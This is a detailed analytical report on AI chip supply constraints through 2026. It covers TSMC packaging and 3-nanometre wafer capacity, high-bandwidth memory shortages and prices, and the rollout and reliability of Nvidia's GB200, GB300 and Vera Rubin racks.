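By these estimates, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, so they could hardly have made more chips without new packaging lines. TSMC then added capacity quickly, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. The remaining 14–17% includes other companies' chips and errors in the estimates, as well as spare capacity. Some of the spare capacity was probably for the older CoWoS-S, since the industry reported stocks of it building up in mid-2025 while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needs remained in short supply.

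Epoch AI's announcement puts the four designers' share of leading-edge logic wafer capacity at about 11% in 2024 and 2025, while its methodology gives 7.1% for 2024 and about 10% for 2025. The methodology's figures fit its other data better. The designers spent an estimated $3.1 billion on logic in 2024, enough for about 177,000 wafers at $17,500 each, or 7% of that year's supply.

Leading-edge factories were busy in 2025, but AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. At 19 GPUs per wafer, a $17,500 wafer adds about $920 to the cost of a Blackwell GPU. A GB300 rack costs $3 million to $4 million, or over $40,000 per GPU, so doubling the wafer price would barely affect the buyer. Makers of cheaper consumer devices are less able to absorb such an increase. AI chips already used nearly all advanced packaging capacity, so there was little left to take from other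 buyers.

It is less clear how far wafers go to the highest bidder. TSMC plans capacity with customers years ahead, and on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) its chief executive, C.C. Wei, denied that it would "play favorites" among them. Its business has still shifted strongly towards AI. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and other processors, rose from 55% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while phones fell from 32% to 21%. Computing revenue grew by about $13 billion, nearly all of TSMC's growth. Phone revenue fell by only about $1 billion, so AI has so far taken little away from phones.

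### The case for a 3-nanometre shortage

TSMC makes Blackwell GPUs on its 5-nanometre family of processes, which includes its 4-nanometre process. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, as do Google's latest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3, Nvidia's Vera CPU and many new networking chips. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek use the same process for phone chips. Chiam, Xie and Wang argue in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, March 2026) that this sudden convergence made 3-nanometre wafers one of the tightest limits on AI, if not the tightest.

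Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. They project that AI chips, with the CPUs and networking chips around them, will take just under 60% of its 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. As that share rises, AI companies can gain less by outbidding other customers. Taking every remaining wafer would increase their supply by about two-thirds at a 60% share, but by only about one-sixth at 86%. TSMC cannot quickly add machines because it first has to build cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house them.

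In January 2026 TSMC's management named its own wafer supply, rather than electricity, as the main limit on AI, according to a summary of the call in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In April Wei expected supply to remain very tight into 2027. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips exceeded supply by more than 30–50%. Wei declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap". 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that in October Wei still called the gap large and could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

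Some evidence points the other way, or at least against treating 3-nanometre wafers as the single limit:

- Supply has grown quickly. The process brought in 23% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and 33% a year later, when total revenue was 41% higher. Revenue from 3-nanometre wafers therefore roughly doubled. Higher prices may explain part of this, but probably not most of it.
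- Customers may overstate what they need. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC has to make its own judgment of total demand.
- Packaging may be just as scarce. Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" in March. Four months later Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

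The last of these is the most serious problem for their argument. Analysts' figures suggest that CoWoS capacity will grow 43% in 2026, from about 70,000 wafers per month to about 100,000, after nearly doubling in 2025. TSMC forecasts faster growth in its AI accelerator revenue, at 55–60% a year between 2024 and 2029, and chips keep needing larger packages. However, Nvidia has had H200s packaged by Amkor, and Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB, a competing packaging technology from Intel. Wei welcomed the competition, since chips packaged elsewhere still use TSMC's wafers. TSMC has also signed a packaging deal with GlobalFoundries, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call.

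Weaker phone sales could free some wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for phones in 2026 to Rubin would produce about 0.7 million more GPUs. That is about 6 GPUs per wafer, a third of the number calculated above for a GPU with two dies of the same size. Low early yields and Rubin's extra input and output dies could explain some of the difference, but the gain may well be larger than estimated. The extra GPUs would still need memory and packaging.

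A general shortage of leading-edge manufacturing is therefore likely through 2027, but the main bottleneck can shift between wafers, packaging and memory within months. Computing power can also grow without more wafers, because a Rubin GPU has about the same main-die area as a Blackwell GPU but trains models faster.

### TSMC's expansion

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on factories and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It first budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, then raised this to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. About 70–80% goes to advanced processes, and 10–20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it must spend at least $19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the range. Capacity will grow by less than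 the budget, because part of the increase covers higher tool prices, which chief executive C.C. Wei named as the second reason for it, after demand.

Money spent now brings few wafers soon. By Wei's account, a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to full output. One begun in 2026 would thus reach full output between 2029 and 2031. In October, according to a transcript published by 张, in *台积电法说会*, TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide and gave these dates for new 3-nanometre production:

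| Site | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

None of these will add to output in 2026. For now, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3 nanometres, sharing work between production lines and getting more wafers out of existing machines. It expects to more than double annual capacity for its 2-nanometre family in 2027. This should help AI companies indirectly as phone makers move to the newer process.

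TSMC's first Arizona fab has been in high-volume production since late 2024. The company has finished building the second and is installing its equipment. The third was under construction by January 2026, when TSMC was still applying for permits for a fourth fab and its first Arizona packaging plant. TSMC cannot turn Arizona wafers into finished AI chips on site until that plant opens. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, but it gave no schedule for spending the money.

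### Lithography machines

Every new leading-edge fab needs EUV machines, so ASML's output ultimately limits how fast TSMC and its competitors can expand. Memory makers need them too, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's machines. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028, which would bring little relief before then.

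There is little evidence that EUV machines were the main limit in 2026. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans because it orders equipment well in advance. In October it said the supply of tools was tight but kept its spending plan. Chiam and colleagues name cleanroom space as the more immediate constraint, and the machines are likely to matter more once the new buildings are ready.

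ASML's newest lithography machines, called High-NA EUV, print finer patterns than standard EUV machines but expose only half the area at once. A die as large as the H100's would need two exposures joined together. TSMC plans to adopt these machines in 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. Until then, its leading-edge output will depend on how many standard EUV machines it can get and how many wafers it can run through each.

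## High-bandwidth memory

Every Blackwell or Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of HBM, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's supply. As TSMC added packaging lines during 2025, HBM became the scarcest input for AI chips, and it is also the most expensive.

### How a stack is made

HBM consists of DRAM, the kind of memory used in PCs and phones, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The maker etches thousands of narrow holes into each DRAM die and fills them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the wires are exposed and the wafer is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. Next, it bonds eight or twelve of these dies in a stack with their wires aligned. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the GPU.

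This gives the stack a very wide connection. A DDR5 module, the ordinary memory in a PC, sends 64 bits at a time. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Blackwell, sends 1,024. A circuit board cannot carry that many wires so close together, so the stack has to sit next to the logic die on the interposer. Micron's HBM3E sends at least 9.2 gigabits per second over each of those connections, according to Sean (2026), in *HBM3E vs HBM4*, so one stack delivers:

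1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,180 gigabytes per second

HBM needs much more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. The vertical wires and the extra circuits for the wide connection take up space on every die, and one bad die or bond can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of success, 92% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 89% of twelve-layer ones. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* cites Micron's 2024 statement that HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5. It also cites a TrendForce estimate that HBM will take 22% of the three makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of DRAM bits. That works out to 2.9 times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, close to Micron's figure.

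### Why a model's speed depends on memory

A model that writes text has to read its parameters from memory for every new token. Take a dense model with 200 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each on a single B300. The GPU reads 8,000 gigabytes per second and does 5 × 10^15 operations per second, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token:

Reading: 200 ÷ 8,000 = 0.025 seconds

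Arithmetic: 2 × 200 × 10^9 ÷ (5 × 10^15) = 0.00008 seconds

The model can therefore generate at most 40 tokens per second for one user, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would barely increase the output rate. A Rubin GPU, with 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, raises the limit to 96 tokens per second.

Operators make better use of the chip by serving many users at once, because the GPU can read the parameters once for all of them. In this example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 users, though each would still get no more than 40 tokens per second. In practice, memory bandwidth remains the limit beyond that number, because the GPU must also read each user's stored context. Training depends less on bandwidth because it processes many thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

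### How memory became the bottleneck in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 62% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024. Chinese companies were stockpiling much of the rest ahead of US export controls. Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024. The controls then closed the Chinese market. The four US companies' share jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising until they used nearly all of the supply in the second half of the year. Nvidia's share rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025.

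The four companies' share would have risen when Chinese buyers left even if the four had bought no more memory than before, so the rise alone doesn't prove a shortage. They were also buying much more, because each new chip carries more memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the B300 has 288, in eight stacks of twelve dies, so a GB300 rack, with 72 B300s, contains 6,912 DRAM dies in its HBM alone. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three makers had effectively sold out and that customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

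Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. These totals exclude the CPUs, networking, cooling and buildings around the AI chips.

### HBM4 and Nvidia's qualification tests

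Rubin uses HBM4, which doubles the number of data connections per stack to 2,048. The industry standard, published in April 2025, specifies speeds of up to 8 gigabits per second per connection, or about 2 terabytes per second per stack. Nvidia originally targeted 22 terabytes per second for a GPU with eight stacks, which requires 10.7 gigabits per second per connection, a third above the standard. It now lists 19.2 terabytes per second, which requires 9.4 gigabits per second per connection, still 17% above the standard.

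Before a memory maker can supply HBM4 to Nvidia, Nvidia checks the layout of the connections, the timing of the signals and how the stack works with the rest of the package. It repeats these checks for each generation of GPU. Nvidia certified all three makers' HBM4 in June 2026, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026). TechSoda argues that certification has replaced production capacity as the real bottleneck. This is true for an individual supplier, which can lose most of a generation's orders by failing, but it is less convincing for the industry as a whole, because three certified makers still could not meet demand.

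Qualification did delay some supply, though. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it would begin shipping HBM4 that quarter, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). According to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026), TrendForce reported in June 2026 that the company was having trouble aligning HBM4's data signals. This delayed validation, pushed full volume production into the third quarter and led SK Hynix to move some capacity to ordinary DRAM. Samsung had been shipping in volume since February, according to the same article.

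Counterpoint, a market research firm, put SK Hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. One quarter earlier, SK Hynix had 58% and Samsung 21%. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. That is doubtful, because Bernstein worked from regional export statistics, and its growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level in the second quarter, which contradicts Counterpoint. Applying the same growth rates (33% for Samsung, 11% for SK Hynix) to Counterpoint's shares leaves SK Hynix ahead, with about 47% to Samsung's 37%, if Micron's HBM grew as fast as its other DRAM. Samsung said that its HBM share had reached the level of its DRAM share, which was 38%. This fits the 37% figure better than it fits Bernstein's estimate.

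In August, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more stacks with eight layers instead of twelve, to ease problems with heat, packaging yield and availability (Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). The same number of DRAM dies makes 50% more of these stacks. Each stack keeps its full bandwidth but holds 24 gigabytes instead of 36, so a Rubin GPU with only eight-layer stacks would have 192 gigabytes. This would increase the number of GPUs and their total computing power in H100-equivalents, but reduce the memory per GPU. It will not help soon, because Samsung and SK Hynix are aiming to start volume shipments in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

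### Supply and prices in late 2026

All three makers reported record results in the autumn of 2026 and said their 2027 supply was largely sold. The table draws on Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, and, for Micron's investor call, 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
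| Latest quarter ended | September | September | 3 September |
| Profit margin | 80% (operating) | 72% (operating, chip division) | 87% (gross) |
| HBM for 2027 | Volumes and prices agreed | Sold out | Mostly agreed |
| Long-term contracts | 14 customers, over half of 2027–28 capacity | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | 26 agreements, about $150 billion |
| Expected shortage | Through 2030 | Into 2028 | No end in sight |

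SK Hynix called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, and customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. But signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the "sold out" claim also counts purchases still under discussion. Customers who fear a shortage may also ask for more than they need.

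Prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, and prices for all DRAM, including HBM, to rise 15–20%. Price caps in long-term contracts now apply to about half of purchases, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

HBM prices will rise much more in 2027. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's report that a 36-gigabyte stack could go from $600 to $1,300. The higher price is about $4.50 per gigabit, within TrendForce's November range of $3 to $5.50. At that price, the HBM in one Rubin GPU would cost $10,400, roughly ten times the cost of the GPU's share of a logic wafer. The HBM in a rack would cost about $400,000 more than at the old price.

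The increase came about because ordinary DRAM has become more profitable than HBM. Bernstein estimates that HBM made up about 13% of Samsung's and SK Hynix's combined DRAM revenue in the third quarter. If HBM used close to 22% of their DRAM wafers, a wafer of ordinary DRAM earned nearly twice as much as a wafer of HBM. Doubling the price of HBM would make the two roughly equal. Consistent with this, Micron said that higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap between its margins on HBM and ordinary DRAM. AI chip designers now have to outbid buyers of server, PC and phone memory for the same wafers.

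TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) predicts that memory, including flash storage, will rise from 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe because TrendForce expects total spending to grow 50%, so spending on everything else would have to shrink by about 9%. Yet Nvidia forecast in August that its revenue would grow 70% in its next fiscal year, although it also warned of memory shortages (Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026)).

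### Phones and PCs

The supply of ordinary DRAM would be about 28% larger if makers used their HBM wafers for it instead, based on TrendForce's figures for wafers and bits. Cloud companies also contributed to the squeeze by ordering more ordinary DRAM for the CPUs in their servers, and these extra orders drove the price increases in the third quarter.

Memory makers have shifted capacity from phones and PCs to servers. According to TrendForce's fourth-quarter outlook, reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), smartphone production keeps shrinking as manufacturers run out of memory they bought cheaply. PC makers are still buying heavily despite weak sales because they expect their supply to shrink in 2027. Some are considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, to save money, although its makers are phasing it out.

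Samsung both makes memory and uses it in its phones. Its memory revenue reached a record 140.7 trillion won in the third quarter, while its phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion (박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*). Micron earned an 88% margin on memory for consumer devices while shipping less of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Smaller Taiwanese companies have moved into the older products that the three largest memory makers are leaving, and Nanya's DRAM revenue grew 60% in one quarter.

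### New plants and the next price cycle

SK Hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full capacity at the end of 2026 and plans to ramp up the first plant at its Yongin site during 2027. Micron will spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second. Most of the increase is for buildings, which won't add supply until 2028 or later. Output will also grow more slowly than the number of plants because HBM takes more wafer area per bit and, according to Samsung, the next two generations will need larger dies with more layers of metal wiring.

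Memory has a long history of booms that ended in price collapses. High prices led every maker to expand, and the new plants opened at about the same time. Forecasters often failed to predict the downturn. In November 2018 the industry's statistics body, WSTS, predicted that memory revenue would fall 0.3% in 2019, but it fell 32.6%.

Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that long-term contracts are replacing this pattern, at least for now. SK Hynix's contracts usually run for five years and include deposits. Micron's customers must pay even if they do not take the memory, and they have backed their contracts with $32 billion, mostly in cash. But this protection is limited, because Micron's $150 billion of contracted sales equals about two and a half quarters of revenue at the rate it forecasts for the current quarter, while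 some of the agreements run to 2031. SK Hynix's contract prices can also move with the market within an agreed band.

To guard against a glut, SK Hynix is building the shells of new plants early but will open cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This makes overproduction less likely if its competitors do the same.

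Even the more cautious analysts do not predict that prices will fall in 2027. TrendForce expects increases in ordinary DRAM prices to slow from 5–10% in the first quarter to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That adds up to a rise of 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

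A shortage of HBM through 2027 is very likely, since makers have sold most of that year's output and few new plants can add to it in time. Forecasts for 2029 or 2030 are much less certain. In October 2025 SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight in 2027, and a year later it expected a general memory shortage through 2030, so its forecasts seem to follow its current orders. The new plants will open whether or not AI spending keeps growing. If spending slows, makers can switch HBM lines to ordinary DRAM, as SK Hynix did in 2026, and prices could then fall across the memory market.

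## The rollout of GB200 and GB300 and the handover to Vera Rubin

Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72 in March 2024, but it did not ship in large numbers until spring 2025. Its successors rolled out faster. The GB300 became Nvidia's best-selling system about seven months after the company announced it, and Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments.

### The design fault of 2024

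The first Blackwell design produced working GPUs, but too many came out defective. SemiAnalysis traced the problem to the packaging. The dies, the silicon bridges between them and the organic material around the bridges expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package and break connections. In August 2024 Nvidia said that, to raise the yield, it had changed one of the GPU's masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern for each layer. In October 2024 Jensen Huang said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

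Such a change takes months, because TSMC has to run wafers through the altered layers and then package and test the new chips. Press reports at the time put the delay at about three months. Nvidia still sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter ended January 2025, the first with volume shipments.

### Who builds and tests a rack

Nvidia designs nearly all of the rack but leaves most of the assembly to Taiwanese contract manufacturers, chiefly Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. These companies have little freedom to change the design. Lockwood compared several suppliers' cooling assemblies for Vera Rubin at Nvidia's 2026 conference and found them identical down to the placement of the screws. A supplier that deviated might save a few dollars on parts but would risk missing the launch, when the racks are worth the most. Nvidia also keeps most of the profit. Its gross margin in fiscal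 2024 was 72.7%, while Foxconn's was 6.25%.

Manufacturers test each tray, then the whole rack. For the rack test, they connect coolant and power and run all 72 GPUs under load, so the NVLink cables carry full traffic for the first time. The operator tests the racks again at the data center after joining them into a cluster.

The rack test can limit output because the factory needs the same kind of power and cooling as a data center. If factories build 1,000 racks a week and run each one for two days at 130 kilowatts, about 286 racks are on test at any moment, drawing 37 megawatts.

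A rack that passes its tests may still be months from useful work. The operator needs a hall with enough power and a coolant loop, and has to connect thousands of network cables, repeat the tests and replace whatever failed on the way. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the large cloud companies needed only about a month to put Vera Rubin racks to work, twice as fast as with the Grace Blackwell generation. This implies about two months for the older racks, presumably at sites that already had power.

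Models trained on the racks took much longer to appear. By Lockwood's account, Microsoft had a GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI didn't release a model trained even partly on such racks until more than a year later. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis still knew of no large training run completed on GB200 racks, and it blamed immature software and poor reliability. Nvidia hopes to shorten installation with DSX POD, a modular design for whole sections of a data center. According to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November 2026 call, Nvidia says this will cut deployment from months to weeks. The first customers will receive it in early 2027.

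### Leaks, heat and bad connections

Assembling whole racks exposed faults that tests on single trays could not reveal. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that manufacturers had struggled for months with overheating, coolant leaks, software bugs and unreliable connections between chips:

- **Heat.** Nvidia had its suppliers revise the rack's design several times in late 2024, before volume production.
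- **Leaks.** A GB200 rack has many coolant joints, and a leak at any one of them can damage expensive electronics. Manufacturers responded with more checks before shipping.
- **Connections.** Each GPU needs working links to all 18 switch chips, so the cable cartridges contain thousands of copper wires and a single bad contact can spoil a test. Manufacturers worked with Nvidia to find and fix these faults early in 2025.

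The delays from each problem are hard to separate, but together they probably added up to one or two quarters, since Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips in volume by January 2025 but was still reporting a recovery in rack production that May. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which covered the three months to April 2025, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that manufacturing yields had improved significantly and that the racks were now generally available. In the meantime, Nvidia could sell some Blackwell GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers, so the rack problems did not leave all of the chips idle.

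### How many racks

Kress also said on that call that major hyperscalers were "each deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks", or 72,000 GPUs, per week. The word "each" is almost certainly wrong. The trade publication CIO Dive reported the same figure as a total for all the large cloud providers, which is far more plausible. At 72,000 GPUs per week, one hyperscaler would have installed about 1.6 million between the call and the end of October 2025. Two would have installed more than the 3 million packaged Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped to all its customers by then.

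Nvidia's next call, in August 2025, supports this reading. Nvidia put its manufacturing partners' combined output at about 1,000 racks per week and expected it to rise. At that rate, they would produce about 13,000 racks, or 936,000 GPUs, per quarter.

The 3 million GPUs would fill at most 42,000 racks, and the true number was lower because many of the GPUs went into eight-GPU servers. Nvidia does not publish rack counts, so figures for later periods depend on analysts. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026) forecasts that the combined value of GB300 and Vera Rubin racks will rise 214% in 2027, to more than $710 billion. This implies about $226 billion in 2026. At $3 million to $4 million per rack, that would be 57,000 to 75,000 racks, or roughly 1,100 to 1,400 per week. The count would be somewhat lower if the total includes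 many of the more expensive Vera Rubin racks.

TrendForce also expects the number of racks to grow by more than 50% in 2027 and Vera Rubin racks to cost about twice as much as GB300 racks. These figures fit together only if growth is well above 50% or prices rise further:

710 ÷ 226 ≈ 3.14

3.14 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.1

With 50% more racks, the average price would have to more than double, although GB300s will still make up part of the 2027 total. If a third of the racks sold in 2027 were GB300s at their current price, the average would rise by only two-thirds, so the number of racks would have to grow by almost 90%. However, TrendForce says higher wafer and HBM costs could raise prices further.

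### Why the GB300 came faster

Nvidia unveiled the GB300 in March 2025, and the large cloud companies had sample systems by early May. It has the same architecture, size, and electrical and mechanical specifications as the GB200, so manufacturers could keep their production lines and operators could put the new racks in halls built for the old ones. What they had learned from a year of leaks and bad connections in the GB200 also applied to the GB300.

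According to the Financial Times, Nvidia had planned to use a new board in the GB300 that would have let technicians replace individual GPUs, but it told suppliers in April 2025 that it would return to the GB200's board because of installation problems. This made the GB300 harder to repair than planned but quicker to build.

The switch still interrupted production. Nvidia said that factories converted to the GB300 in late July and early August 2025 and then returned to full speed. It also said that its inventory rose from $11 billion to $15 billion in one quarter to support Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra (S&P Global, 2025).

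By the quarter ended October 2025, the GB300 brought in about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The GB200's generation had taken much longer to reach a comparable point. Blackwell first made up most of Nvidia's computing revenue in the quarter ended April 2025, 13 months after Nvidia announced it.

### Revenue by generation

Nvidia does not regularly break down its sales by chip generation, but its earnings calls include enough figures to compile a partial record. The first column of figures includes networking equipment.

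| Quarter ended | Data center revenue | What Nvidia has disclosed about generations |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | Blackwell $11 billion |
| April 2025 | $39 billion | Blackwell nearly 70% of computing revenue, or about $24 billion |
| July 2025 | $41 billion | GB300 shipments begin |
| October 2025 | $51 billion | GB300 about $27 billion, GB200 about $14 billion, Hopper about $2 billion |
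| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | Mostly Blackwell |
| April 2026 | $75 billion | Mostly Blackwell, with strong demand for the GB300 |
| July 2026 | $89 billion | Mostly Blackwell |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | Vera Rubin nearly $20 billion, Hopper at least $2.4 billion |

The split for October 2025 is an estimate. Subtracting $8.2 billion of networking revenue from data center revenue of $51 billion leaves about $43 billion, and subtracting Hopper revenue leaves $41 billion for Blackwell. The GB300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, though these "GB300" sales may include B300 chips in ordinary servers.

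Nvidia's data center revenue also rose by almost half between October 2025 and April 2026, even though Blackwell remained the main product. The company's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) attributes this growth mainly to demand for the GB300 from AI labs and hyperscalers, which had each deployed hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs by then.

### Failures in service

Operators rarely publish failure rates for GB200 racks. The best public baseline comes from the older H100. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, most of them caused by hardware. That is one interruption for every 2,100 days of work by a single GPU:

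Server with 8 GPUs: 2,100 ÷ 8 ≈ one every 260 days

Rack with 72 GPUs: 2,100 ÷ 72 ≈ one every 29 days

Cluster with 100,000 GPUs: 2,100 ÷ 100,000 ≈ one every 30 minutes

A GB200 rack would therefore have about one interruption a month even if its parts were as reliable as the H100's. Most of these interruptions don't have to stop the whole rack, because a technician can replace a faulty tray. Software can also save its progress regularly and restart on spare GPUs. Faults in the cable cartridges are worse, because a bent pin puts all 72 GPUs out of service.

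Lockwood recalls many reliability problems with the GB200's switches and cabling, so its early failure rate was probably above this baseline. He also argues that failures matter more as operators move from training to inference. A lab training a new kind of model expects some interruptions, but a company that serves a model to customers loses revenue whenever a rack is down. Nvidia's benchmarks measure tokens per second, so they don't show how much downtime reduces an operator's yearly output and income.

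Nvidia is changing the design in response. In the rack planned for Rubin Ultra, a fixed board will replace the cartridges, and the fragile pins will be on the removable switch trays. Rubin Ultra will also be able to keep running when a switch fails. But the new switch trays are very large, and Lockwood estimates that losing one would cut the rack's NVLink bandwidth by about 17%. Operators would have to keep expensive spares.

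Nvidia also sells Rubin GPUs in groups of eight, and a single rack can hold 16 of these groups. Lockwood sees this as a test of whether buyers think the large NVLink network is worth its fragility. The network is probably worth it for companies that serve the largest mixture-of-experts models, because running those models involves a lot of traffic between GPUs.

### The handover to Vera Rubin

In November 2025 Nvidia had working Rubin silicon and expected to ramp up production in the second half of 2026. By April 2026, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) had cut Rubin's expected share of the year's high-end GPU shipments from 29% to 22% and raised Blackwell's from 61% to 71%. TrendForce attributed Rubin's delays to HBM4 validation, the move to a new network card, much higher power consumption and the difficulty of tuning the more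 advanced liquid cooling. Hopper's expected share fell from 10% to 7% because of uncertainty over sales to China.

The change hardly affected the forecast number of GPUs, but it had a larger effect on their computing power. TrendForce lowered its forecast for shipment growth in the year only from 26.8% to about 26%, since Nvidia could ship more Blackwells instead. If each Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents (H100e), each Blackwell as 2.5 and each Hopper as 1, the average GPU shipped in 2026 falls from 4.2 H100e to 3.8. Nvidia's high-end shipments would provide about 10% less peak computing power than in the earlier forecast. The loss in training capacity would be smaller, because Rubin's measured advantage in training is well below its rated advantage.

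Nvidia's suppliers were more optimistic. *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that they expected to finish the transition in the second quarter and see orders rise from the third. Nvidia began ramping up component production in the spring and made its first revenue shipments of complete racks in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. This was within Nvidia's public schedule, though later than TrendForce had first assumed.

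Racks were soon running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius (Blackwood, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, 2026). Nvidia did not publish a shipment count or an average price, but it said Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter ended 25 October 2026. If a Vera Rubin rack costs $6 million to $8 million, twice as much as a GB300 rack, that revenue corresponds to about 2,500 to 3,300 racks, with 180,000 to 240,000 GPUs. The real number could be higher, because other suppliers receive part of the price of a rack, or lower, if the revenue includes CPUs and networking sold separately.

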